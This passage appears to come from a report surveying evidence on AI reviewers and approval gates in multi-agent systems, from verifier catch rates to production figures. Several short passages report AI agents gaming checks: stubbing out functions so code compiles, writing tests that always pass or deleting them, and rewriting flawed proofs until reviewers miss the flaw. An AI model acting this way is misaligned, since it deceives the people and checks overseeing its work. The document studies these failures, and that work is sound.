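Reviewers that can run the work seem to matter most. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) presents a system that translates whole software projects into another programming language. Removing its validator lowered its performance on tests by 30.3%, more than removing the planner (25.3%) or the agent that analyses the original code (22.7%). Without the validator, the translator had to check its own translations in the same session it wrote them, so the experiment comes close to comparing separate review with self-certification. However, the translator also lost the validator's feedback, which had helped it repair mistakes. Similarly, *AgentForge* (2026)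 found that the tester and the debugger together contributed the most on 100 bug-fixing tasks.

Review also helped with a problem much like the invented Polish figure. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026) counted "false gaps", such as a claim that a library of biological parts lacks something it contains. Over 50 requests, the system produced 3 false gaps with its review stage and 10 without it. In one case, it retrieved a logic-gate part but labelled it as not retrieved, then claimed that the library had none. The numbers are small, and results varied from run to run even with the review stage, so the paper treats the difference as descriptive.

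In two other systems, the reviewer made little difference to the scores. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers answer their peer reviewers. Its checkers verify, among other things, that a planned reply covers every point, yet removing them slightly raised the coverage score, from 4.51 to 4.54. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) tests a system that turns customer reviews into business advice. Adding the evaluator to a reduced version of this system changed the quality score by −0.2, +1.2 and −0.4 points out of 100 in three industries. In the one industry with token counts, the evaluator more than doubled token use, from about 30,000 to 71,737.

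A small change in an overall score can hide larger changes in precision (the share of reported findings that are right) and recall (the share of right findings that the system reports). *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) reports that removing the critic lowered a score combining the two by only 0.5 points, but precision fell by 3.0 points and recall rose by 1.6. The critic had been removing some right findings as well as wrong ones, which is the trade-off between catch rate and false rejections. Whether the critic is worth having depends on how much worse a wrong finding is than a missing one.

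In the same system, the most valuable component was a step that re-evaluates each repair before it can affect later rounds. Removing this step lowered performance by 3.0 points, six times the drop from removing the critic. This is only one system, but the result favours reviewing every resubmission over assuming the worker has fixed the fault.

Another weakness of most such comparisons is that removing the reviewer also removes the computation it used and the rework it caused. The rework can be the larger of the two. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares a panel of four critics with four successive rounds of review. The critics cost about $0.14 per trial in both cases, but the worker, including its revisions, cost $0.48 with the panel and $0.63 with the successive rounds. The panel was cheaper because the worker received all the objections together instead of having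 to revise again after each round.

Rework doesn't always help much. *ExecuGraph* (2026) tests a system for writing server software. Allowing up to two retries raised the number of solved tasks from 22 to 23 out of 30 and increased token use by about 10%. A team without a reviewer could have used those tokens for a longer first attempt, for example.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) comes closest to a comparison using equal computation. It examines how to check artificial websites on which agents train. With nearly the same number of tokens, a group of verifiers that focused on the most likely defects raised the share of workable tasks to 87.4%, from 70.4% with a single verifier. So how a system organises review can matter even when the amount of computation stays the same. But both versions had reviewers, so the comparison doesn't show whether required approval is worth the computation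 it uses. To test that, researchers would have to give two teams the same total computation, require approval in only one, let the other use the difference for its workers, and count the errors in what each team accepts.

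## Experiments on how well AI reviewers detect faulty work

A builder needs to know a reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate to predict how much faulty work a review gate will let through, but few experiments report both. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifiers used to train models, gives two examples from mathematics. On a set of 500 problems, a language model acting as verifier passed 33.6% of the wrong answers, a catch rate of 66.4%, and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical answers, passed only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

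For a worker that errs 10% of the time and retries until it passes, the retry formula gives an error rate among accepted work of 4.3% with the first verifier and 0.4% with the second. Each accepted answer would take about 1.3 attempts with the first and 1.8 with the second. The stricter verifier seems better if attempts take little compute. However, the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted, which may make them easier to spot than a worker's real mistakes.

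The survey also reports that when verifiers disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong. This supports letting a single objection block acceptance, at least for mathematics.

### The same documents under different reviewers

The worker itself, the same model in a new session, or a different model can review an answer, and any of them can run tests or open the sources. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared these three kinds of reviewer on the same 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents and then planted five errors in each. The reviewers listed the faults they saw, and a program matched these to the 150 planted errors.

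| Reviewer | What it saw | Share of planted errors found | Share of findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | the whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second reread | the whole conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | the document | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | the document | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the document | 29.3% | 29.2% |
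| GPT-5.4 | the document | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Every reviewer missed most of the errors. GPT-5.4 found the most, but its lead over the new Claude session on a score combining the last two columns could be due to chance. Only the second reread was statistically distinguishable from the new session, and it did worse. Rereading work in the same conversation therefore seems a poor use of a second review.

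The reviewers listed findings but did not accept or reject documents, so these figures don't measure how often a gate would stop faulty work. They also can't give a false rejection rate, because all 30 documents were faulty. About seven in ten findings matched no planted error, though some of those may have been real, unplanted faults. A gate that blocked a document over any finding would probably also reject a lot of sound work.

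Results also varied widely between runs. In three runs with the same instructions, the new Claude session found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. That spread is larger than most of the differences between reviewers in the table, so a builder who tests two reviewers once each could easily choose the worse one.

The comparison between rereading and a new session is the weakest part of the experiment. Song excluded one run of rereading because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he couldn't confirm that they came from real reviews. A Claude session had transcribed the other same-model results, and no raw output survives to check them against. Many of the new session's reviews were in English, so the matching program, which looked for Korean keywords, may have missed some correct findings.

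Song also measured how many errors pairs of reviews found. One new Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude sessions found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% on the 29 documents where both reviews succeeded, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be due to chance. Adding GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger model, not because it came from another company.

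Which reviewer did best also depended on the material. The new Claude session had the best combined score on code, while every reviewer from another company beat every Claude session on the tutorials. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

### When models judge their own answers

By 2024, researchers had found that models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback, and that they favoured their own text over that of others. This self-preference matters for a required approval if it leads a reviewer to approve wrong work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to factual questions. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer and judged whether the answer was right. Verifying its own answers was therefore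 more like reviewing them in a new session than rereading them.

The main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy without review. In the notation of the retry formula, this is p − e, the amount by which review lowers the error rate. Verifier gain predicted fairly well the results when 12 of the models retried until a verifier accepted their answer, making up to ten attempts.

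The gain was smallest when models verified their own answers, larger when they verified answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they verified answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled the solver's.

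Bias may not be the whole explanation. Some models already check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves less for a separate review to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from two older families.

Review helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics, and least with questions that require specialised or general knowledge. Checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving it, whereas checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A reviewer that can't open the trade association's page likewise has to check the Polish figure from memory.

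Tests of newer models mostly agree, but they also show that self-preference is hard to separate from ability. *PROVE* (2026) measured how well verifiers rank right answers above wrong ones on questions about medical images, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Verification by another model scored 0.821, and self-verification scored 0.726. However, GPT-5.4 did all the cross-model checking, and it scored 0.801 on its own answers while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the advantage of cross-model verification may therefore come from using GPT-5.4, the best checker.

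*Hard2Verify* (2025) had models judge individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so self-preference may not explain Gemini's difficulty with its own work. All three reviewers found errors most easily in solutions by the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4. This was true even of Claude Sonnet 4 itself, which marked nearly every step as correct. The same auditor could therefore catch a smaller share of errors after the builder upgrades the workers, though the total number of errors might still fall because better workers make fewer.

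Self-checking is also unreliable as a measure of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking usually helped small models tell their right answers from their wrong ones on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the results were unstable, and a simple score from the first answer alone often did better. A model that answers with a misconception may well accept it again when checking.

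### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much an auditor from another provider can help with this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Song puts the average at about 60% on HELM, one of the paper's benchmarks. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

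Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, but the provider alone did not reliably predict agreement. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, which is a problem for builders who want both the worker and the auditor to be strong.

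Agreement was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote answered only 84.3% correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where an attractive wrong option can mislead many models at once. A written report can be wrong in more ways, so models may agree less on reports. The percentages count only cases in which both models fail and leave out how often that happens, so they aren't the correlation ρ in the formulas for review.

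Song's experiment allows a rough estimate of ρ for two reviewers. In the first run, the Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 errors, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't show how strongly a worker's own errors correlate with an auditor's misses.

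A reviewer model from a different provider is therefore a reasonable first choice, particularly over one from the worker's own family, but it doesn't guarantee independence. A weak model from another company can be a worse reviewer than the worker's own model. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors than the new Claude session did. The chosen reviewer still needs to be tested on the workers' own mistakes.

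### What the reviewer sees

GitLab's advice to keep the worker's reasoning from the reviewer is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In Song's experiment, the session that had written a document and a new session found about the same number of errors. They also found largely the same errors. On average, both sessions found 59.9% of the errors that either found, which is about the same overlap as between two runs of the same kind of review. The new session saw neither the earlier session's reasoning nor the original request, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the reasoning.

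Seeing someone else's verdict may do more harm. Song describes his earlier pilot, in which later reviewers could read earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts another system's wrong answer more readily when it resembles the mistakes the model would make itself. Two workers with the same error rate can therefore pose different risks, because an auditor is more likely to accept mistakes that resemble its own.

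None of these experiments varied how confident the worker sounded. The closest evidence is a case Huang and colleagues reported, in which a comment claiming a bug had been fixed was enough to get faulty code accepted. As a simple precaution, a gate can remove remarks such as "verified" or "all figures checked" before sending the text to the auditor.

All three reviewers from other companies found slightly more planted errors when they saw only the document, without the request. The share Gemini 2.5 Pro found, for instance, rose from 24.9% to 29.3%. Song suggests that a reviewer with a list of requirements may check the list and overlook other faults, but he didn't test whether these gains could be due to chance.

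An auditor still needs the acceptance criteria, because without them it can't tell that a report meant to cover five countries covers only four. It could read the text once without the criteria and then again with them, although Song didn't test this.

Omissions were among the hardest errors to find. The new Claude session found 48% of the planted factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4, which had the original request in this comparison, found 58% and 21%. An omission leaves nothing in the text for a reviewer to question. With criteria that name every required item, such as a sales figure for each of the five countries, the auditor at least knows what to look for.

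### AgentAuditor

When several workers answer the same question, a reviewer may also defer to the majority. AgentAuditor, mentioned earlier as an alternative to counting votes, is meant to prevent this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe its steps:

1. The system cuts each worker's reasoning into short steps, ideally with one claim or calculation in each.
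2. It places the steps in a tree. If a step closely matches one already at that point, the two share a position, and if not, the tree gains a new branch. The system records which workers took each branch.
3. Wherever the tree divides, the system collects the shared steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch.
4. A language model, the auditor, picks the more reliable branch. It checks the facts and arithmetic, the logic, the assumptions and whether the steps respect the conditions of the problem.
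5. The system follows that branch to the next split and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong, and compare their answers at the end.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so the group needs three of each. One worker adds the cheese and pepperoni slices together too early, even though the pizzas are cut differently. Another counts Kate as a seventh eater. Both errors seem plausible in a full solution but are easy to spot when the auditor sees only the conflicting steps.

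To train the auditor, the researchers take questions with known answers on which the workers disagreed. They find where a right answer and a wrong one split, and train the auditor to prefer the branch that leads to the right one. This is meant to stop the auditor from following wrong majorities, but the current version of the paper also includes cases in which the majority was right. An auditor trained only on wrong majorities could learn to pick the minority every time.

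The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first column of results is an average across four benchmarks and four ways of running the team. MuSiQue and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions.

| How the system picks the answer | Mathematics and general knowledge | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.3 | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| Plain model judge | 55.8 | 30.5 | 58.5 |
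| AgentAuditor without training | not reported | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| AgentAuditor with training | 59.5 | 34.2 | 63.4 |

A plain judge, which reads all the solutions and picks one, did no better overall than counting votes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it strongly favoured the majority. When the majority was wrong but another worker had the right answer, the plain judge chose the right answer in only 6.7% of cases, against 65.4% for AgentAuditor. AgentAuditor didn't gain this advantage by rejecting majorities indiscriminately, since it also did better when the majority was right, keeping the right answer in 97.3% of cases against 89.6%.

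On MuSiQue, the three workers agreed on the answer to 40.1% of the questions, so AgentAuditor had no disagreement to resolve. Only 37.6% of these unanimous answers were correct, and AgentAuditor changed none of them. In 83.1% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong, none of the three workers had the right answer. AgentAuditor must pick one of the existing answers, whereas the auditor in a review gate could reject all three.

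The experiments also used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gain over majority vote was 3 to 4 points with the weakest model and about half a point with the strongest. With current models, the gain on school mathematics could be negligible, although harder tasks may leave more room for improvement.

### Opening sources and running tests

*HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models recognise made-up references. Three models, one of them GPT-5.1 itself, caught between 66% and 73% of the fakes that GPT-5.1 had written. Two of the models missed the same 30 fakes. The paper suggests that a reviewer may need to search a database to catch these, rather than rely on memory.

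A reviewer can check code by running it, much as it can check a claim by opening the source. Automated tests, like AI reviewers, have a catch rate and a false rejection rate. They apply the same standard every time, and a worker's explanations don't affect the results, but they check only what somebody wrote them to check.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated tests with human judgement. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses such tests to score agents' bug fixes in real open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency.

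For that correction, METR mixed in 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their false rejection rate was about a third when measured against the projects' earlier decisions. However, they worked without some of their usual tools.

Some of the AI patches failed review for their style, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. A gate that requires only passing tests would have accepted all of them. The agents came from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they couldn't produce acceptable patches.

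An earlier METR trial, *Research Update* (2025), found a wider gap on larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the patches that METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The problems included missing tests, formatting and general code quality.

Tests can also reject sound work. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 bugs, that had failed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, and they found valid patches for only one bug. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark in February 2026 suggests that tests reject sound work more often. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.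 The results are also compatible because a test can reject correct solutions that were not among METR's few patches.

OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions leave out requirements or mislead the agent. Other tests cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes.

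The audit also compared AI-assisted review with human review. A process that used AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while a team of software engineers marked 249. The difference was largest for tests that covered too little, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the tasks and the agent-assisted process in 4.1%. This fits Song's finding that AI reviewers overlook omissions, since missing coverage is one.

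In a retry loop, an overly strict test can delay acceptance. It can also lead the worker to change correct code until it passes, or to use up its attempts on a fault that doesn't exist. When several attempts look sound but fail the same test, somebody should check the test before asking for another attempt.

Miranda (2026) warns in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* that models supplying their own tests may write ones that pass whatever the code does, or delete the tests altogether. In his system, agents running on models from three companies review every change, and the agent that wrote it must correct it until they approve. He reports no error rates for this system. A simple way to find tests that always pass is to run them on a deliberately broken version of the program, which they should reject.

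## Results from systems in daily use

Developers of systems in daily use can count how often reviewers objected and how often users complained, but they usually can't count the errors nobody noticed, because users' questions don't come with correct answers to check against. Most published figures also come from developers assessing their own systems.

The most detailed record, from Vijayaraghavan and colleagues at the company behind the Team of Rivals, covers 522 sessions in which customers used the product for financial analysis.

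### Where 522 sessions ended

| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the critics the first time | 130 | 24.9% |
| Recovered after objections from the code critic | 337 | 64.6% |
| Recovered after objections from the chart critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Recovered after objections from the final output critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Passed all critics, but the user rejected the result | 41 | 7.9% |

The paper's headline success rate of 92.1% combines the first four rows, so it includes 130 sessions in which the critics had nothing to correct. Critics intervened in the other 392 sessions, and 351 of those (89.5%) recovered. Both percentages depend on a generous definition of success. A session counts as recovered if the user didn't reject the result, and nobody independently checked whether the result was right. A user who asks for a reconciliation because they don't know the answer may not notice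 a $40 error.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also claim that their critics reduced the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. The 75% is the share of sessions in which a critic objected at least once, not the share of results that would have been wrong without critics. The code critic's objections covered syntax errors, faulty logic and misuse of other programs' interfaces. A worker without a critic would have seen the error message from a syntax error as soon as somebody ran the program, and would have tried again. The paper doesn't separate syntax errors from the errors that only a reviewer could have found.

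Some of the objections may also have been wrong. The paper acknowledges that it couldn't measure false rejections, but argues that they correct themselves because later attempts converge on approval. That convergence shows only that the worker eventually satisfied the critic, perhaps by changing code that was already right.

The 86.0% that the paper gives as the code critic's catch rate is the share of the 392 sessions that recovered after the code critic's objections, so for the same reason it is not a catch rate as defined here. The figures for the output critic, which checks the result last, are closer to one because users' rejections reveal some of its misses. Of the 48 sessions that still had a problem at that point, it stopped 7 (14.6%) and let 41 through to the user. A low rate is unsurprising for a late reviewer because the remaining faults have already got past the earlier reviewers.

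The match between the paper's calculated rate of 7.8% and the observed 7.9% isn't evidence that the critics miss different faults. The paper multiplies the rates for its layers of review, but these all come from the same 522 sessions, so the calculation is 392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48, which equals 41/522 regardless of how the critics' errors are related. The code and chart critics never objected in the same session, but that isn't evidence either, because they inspect different things. Testing the Swiss cheese model would require several critics to judge the same faults.

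Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the 41 rejections to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases such as fiscal-year boundaries. They treat roughly 7% as a practical floor for automated review and estimate that another critic as good as the output critic would have saved only six more sessions. That is a reasonable argument against adding a similar critic, but one product's results can't establish a limit for all products. A builder could, for instance, add fiscal-year boundaries to the acceptance criteria. In 30 sessions, the system asked the user for missing documents or details before continuing, which seems a better way to handle ambiguity than another critic.

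None of the 41 rejections came from the 130 sessions that passed the first time. This fits the earlier calculation that work accepted after several attempts is more likely to be wrong. However, the same pattern would appear if a session counted as a first-time pass only when the user accepted it.

### What the retries used

The company charges customers in credits, and the paper reports how many of them went on repeated rounds of work.

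| Extra rounds | Sessions | Average credits per session | Share of credits spent on extra rounds | Share of processing time spent on extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 157 | 22.3 | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| 3–5 | 126 | 45.7 | 31.8% | 21.6% |
| 6 or more | 109 | 101.5 | 48.1% | 27.4% |
| All sessions with retries | 392 | 51.9 | 38.6% | 21.8% |

The paper describes the 38.6% as the system's computational overhead. The extra rounds added about 63% to the credits used in the first rounds. Neither percentage measures how much the critics added, because the first-round credits include the critics' work in that round, and a system without critics would also have needed some retries when its code crashed. The table also leaves out the 130 sessions without retries.

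The sessions with six or more extra rounds made up 28% of the total but used 68% of the credits spent on retries. The paper doesn't break rejections down by number of rounds, though knowing how many of these sessions ended in rejection would help a builder decide when to stop and ask a person.

### One reconciliation task, repeated

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also ran a small comparison on a task with a known answer. The systems had to find a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and a company's expense report. A single agent running on a leading model found it in 6 of 10 trials, reported a wrong amount in 3, and reported no discrepancy in 1, with equal confidence each time. The Team of Rivals found it in 18 of 20 trials and took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with one to two minutes for the single agent.

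These samples are too small to show much. The single agent's true success rate on this task could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, and the team's from 68% to 99%. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven. More trials on the same invoices would narrow those ranges, but they wouldn't show how either system handles other financial work.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the critics contributed, because the team had a planner, ran code on the data and used several models, any of which could have helped. In the two trials the team got wrong, the wrong answer passed its review.

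The code critic's contribution is clearer in a recorded session on a similar set of invoices. Besides the missing invoice numbers mentioned earlier, it found that the extracted data lacked issue dates for the telecommunications invoices and amounts for the cloud-service invoices. The code had run without an error, and later steps would have used the incomplete data to calculate a plausible but wrong result. Catching these gaps is more impressive than catching syntax errors, though a short program that checks for empty required fields could also have done it.

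In another trial, the researchers asked the single agent to verify its work on five cases it had answered correctly. It changed three of the answers to wrong ones. The paper concludes that self-verification reduces accuracy, but the researchers tested no cases in which the first answer was wrong. If the agent abandoned three in five right answers overall, it would have to correct nine in ten wrong ones to get back to its original 60% accuracy. That seems unlikely, but five cases are too few to establish how often it abandons right answers.

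### A month of automated code review

Cloudflare's figures cover far more reviews, but its system reviews work by the company's own engineers instead of a team of AI workers. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, it completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (proposed changes to a codebase), an average of 2.7 per request, including repeat reviews after new commits.

Cloudflare's median AI review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and 99% finished within 10 minutes and 21 seconds. Engineers had often waited hours for a colleague's first review. Some still cancelled the AI review because they thought it had frozen while a model was working. Cloudflare almost eliminated this problem by printing a message every 30 seconds that the model was thinking.

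A review cost $1.19 on average, so a typical merge request cost a little over $3. The price depended on the size of the change:

| Type of change | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 lines | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Up to 100 lines | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Larger or security-sensitive | 78,611 | $1.68 |

The smallest changes get one general reviewer and a coordinator. Giving every change the full set of reviewers would have raised the month's bill by at most about 41%, assuming small changes cost as much to review as large ones. The system recognises security-sensitive changes by their file names and folders, so a one-line change that weakens security in an ordinarily named file could fail to reach the security reviewer.

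Another company might pay more for the same reviews. Cloudflare runs the model behind its documentation and release reviewers on its own platform and counts it as free, although that model processed 11.7 billion input tokens during the month. Cloudflare's costs are also low because the models reuse cached text that they have already processed, with a cache hit rate of 85.7%.

The reviewers reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare deliberately kept the number per review low. In an early experiment, a single prompt with the code change attached had produced vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling where the code already had it. A breakdown by reviewer covers 145,207 of the findings, of which 7,425 were critical, 57,536 were warnings and 80,246 were suggestions. The code quality reviewer reported 87% of the critical findings. Cloudflare writes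 that the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the figure for the code quality reviewer is 8.6%.

These numbers count what the reviewers reported and don't measure how often they were right. Cloudflare praises the reviewers' "impressive accuracy" but gives no catch rate or false rejection rate. The total probably counts some faults more than once, because the coordinator has to repeat every unfixed finding when it reviews a change again.

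People used the "break glass" override 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. This figure, the one Cloudflare is proudest of, is weak evidence of how many blocks were mistaken. The system is biased towards approval, so it may seldom block anything, and the post doesn't report how many merges it blocked. Engineers can also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix", which doesn't count as an override. Some of the 288 overrides may have been unrelated to any finding, since the feature also exists for urgent fixes and outages.

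The company reports that its reviewers often lack information about why engineers designed a system in a particular way, so they can't judge whether a change takes it in the right direction. They can detect when code lacks a lock to keep two processes from changing the same data at once, but they struggle with bugs that appear only when events happen in a certain order. Very large changes, such as one touching 500 files, are expensive to review and can take up much of the coordinator's context.

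### Faults found in code and proofs

Accounts of individual projects have fewer statistics but describe the faults in more detail. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies worked at once, and they translated the 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude.

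Two reviewers, also copies of Claude, checked every line before the system saved it to the project. They saw only the code change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one change, the new code called a library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs, but freed the pipe's memory before the library had finished with it. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The compiler did not detect the error.

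Two reviewers read every line, but they missed many errors that compiling and testing the code later revealed. None of the program worked when the agents finished translating all the files. After they resolved its circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and 972 test files later failed in an early run of the full test suite. Sumner had told the agents not to use the compiler at first because it slowed down the shared machine.

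Some agents then got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within a few hours. The rule was easy to add, but someone had to notice the problem first, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output.

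This process reviewed every line but wasn't a complete review gate. After the reviewers commented, another agent applied their suggestions and the system saved the result. Sumner doesn't describe a second review of the corrected version at that stage, so some code could enter the project in a form that neither reviewer had seen.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system with a stricter rule. Agents research a mathematical question and write a report, which becomes final only when all the AI reviewers have approved it. If the agent in charge can't satisfy them, the system marks the work as unfinished and warns the user.

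The mathematician M. Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. One reviewer found a flaw in an attempted proof, so the system labelled the proof incorrect. Lackenby read the proof and the objection, thought the strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof. A reviewer had also suggested the method that led to the rejected draft. Lackenby would never have seen that draft if the gate had deleted it, so rejected drafts are worth keeping, together with the reviewers' reasons.

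Researchers in economic theory have copied this arrangement. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), work isn't complete until a reviewer approves it, and the system blocks any theorem that has neither a proof nor a label marking it as unproven. In one project, the reviewer examined a scheme meant to reward graders for reporting honestly and showed, in a small worked example, that a grader would do better by always reporting the average expected beforehand. This is a fault in the central idea rather than the presentation, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many such faults the reviewer misses.

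The DeepMind system also did well on a benchmark, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of review. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while its underlying model alone solved 19%. This was a record at the time, though newer models have since scored far higher. Zheng and colleagues credit parallel investigations, enforced review and better tools. The system also had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while the usual test setup limits tokens. When time ran out, it had to give an answer whether or not the reviewers were satisfied.

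### Approved work that was still wrong

The translated version of Bun passed its entire test suite before Sumner merged it. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) appeared afterwards and that all now have fixes. That is a small number for about a million lines of code, though it includes only the problems people noticed. They have had many chances to notice problems, since the programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices after he found the names of 563 Rust files in the Claude Code program on his own computer.

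Retries can also lead a worker to get faulty work past the reviewer. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias". An agent that can't repair a flawed argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. People can also find such arguments hard to untangle. The paper describes the problem as relatively rare but doesn't give a rate.

The earlier formula for retries assumes that the catch rate stays the same across attempts, so it underestimates the error rate if the catch rate falls. On the earlier hard task, which the worker gets wrong 90% of the time, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% would raise the share of accepted work that is wrong from 67% to 86%. The DeepMind system keeps the same reviewers each round, which helps them check whether the agent has dealt with their objections. A builder could add a new reviewer for the final version, preferably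 one running on a different model, since a new copy of the same model might also miss the disguised flaw.

Mathematicians who use the system still check its proofs after it approves them. The system produced proofs of two conjectures for G. Bérczi, and people were still checking them in detail when the paper appeared. Another user, S. Rezchikov, received a proof that held up under careful checking.

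Work can also pass a check because it contains nothing that could fail. Miranda, whose research at Stanford involves coding agents and formal mathematics, uses Lean, which checks mathematical proofs mechanically. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem expresses what the mathematician meant. An agent asked to specify what a program should do could offer the statement "false implies true", which is always true but sets no requirement for the program. Miranda describes this as a risk and doesn't report how often it happened in his work. The heat-pump report has the same weakness if its only criterion is that every figure must appear on the cited page, because a section on Poland with no figures would pass.

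Miranda's workflow has several safeguards besides the mandatory review by models from three companies. A separate step restructures the code, because agents tend to make it longer and more repetitive over time, and reviewers can easily miss this when they look at one change at a time. People also help check the changes, and they make the final decisions. Miranda writes that this approach made him "dramatically more productive", but he gives no figures for time, rejections or remaining faults. His account shows that one researcher found required review practical, but it doesn't establish how much the review improved the work.

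He is also developing ways to test AI reviewers without knowing the right answers. One checks whether a reviewer's verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. This test could expose an erratic reviewer, but a reviewer that made the same mistake every time would pass.

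## The cost of review compared with self-certification

Review uses computation, delays the work and sometimes rejects sound output. In a comparison of team designs by Kim, Gu and colleagues, centralized teams took almost four times as many turns per task as single agents, though some of the extra turns went to planning and merging. Self-certification avoids most of these drawbacks, so a builder needs a reason to require review instead.

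### The case for self-certification

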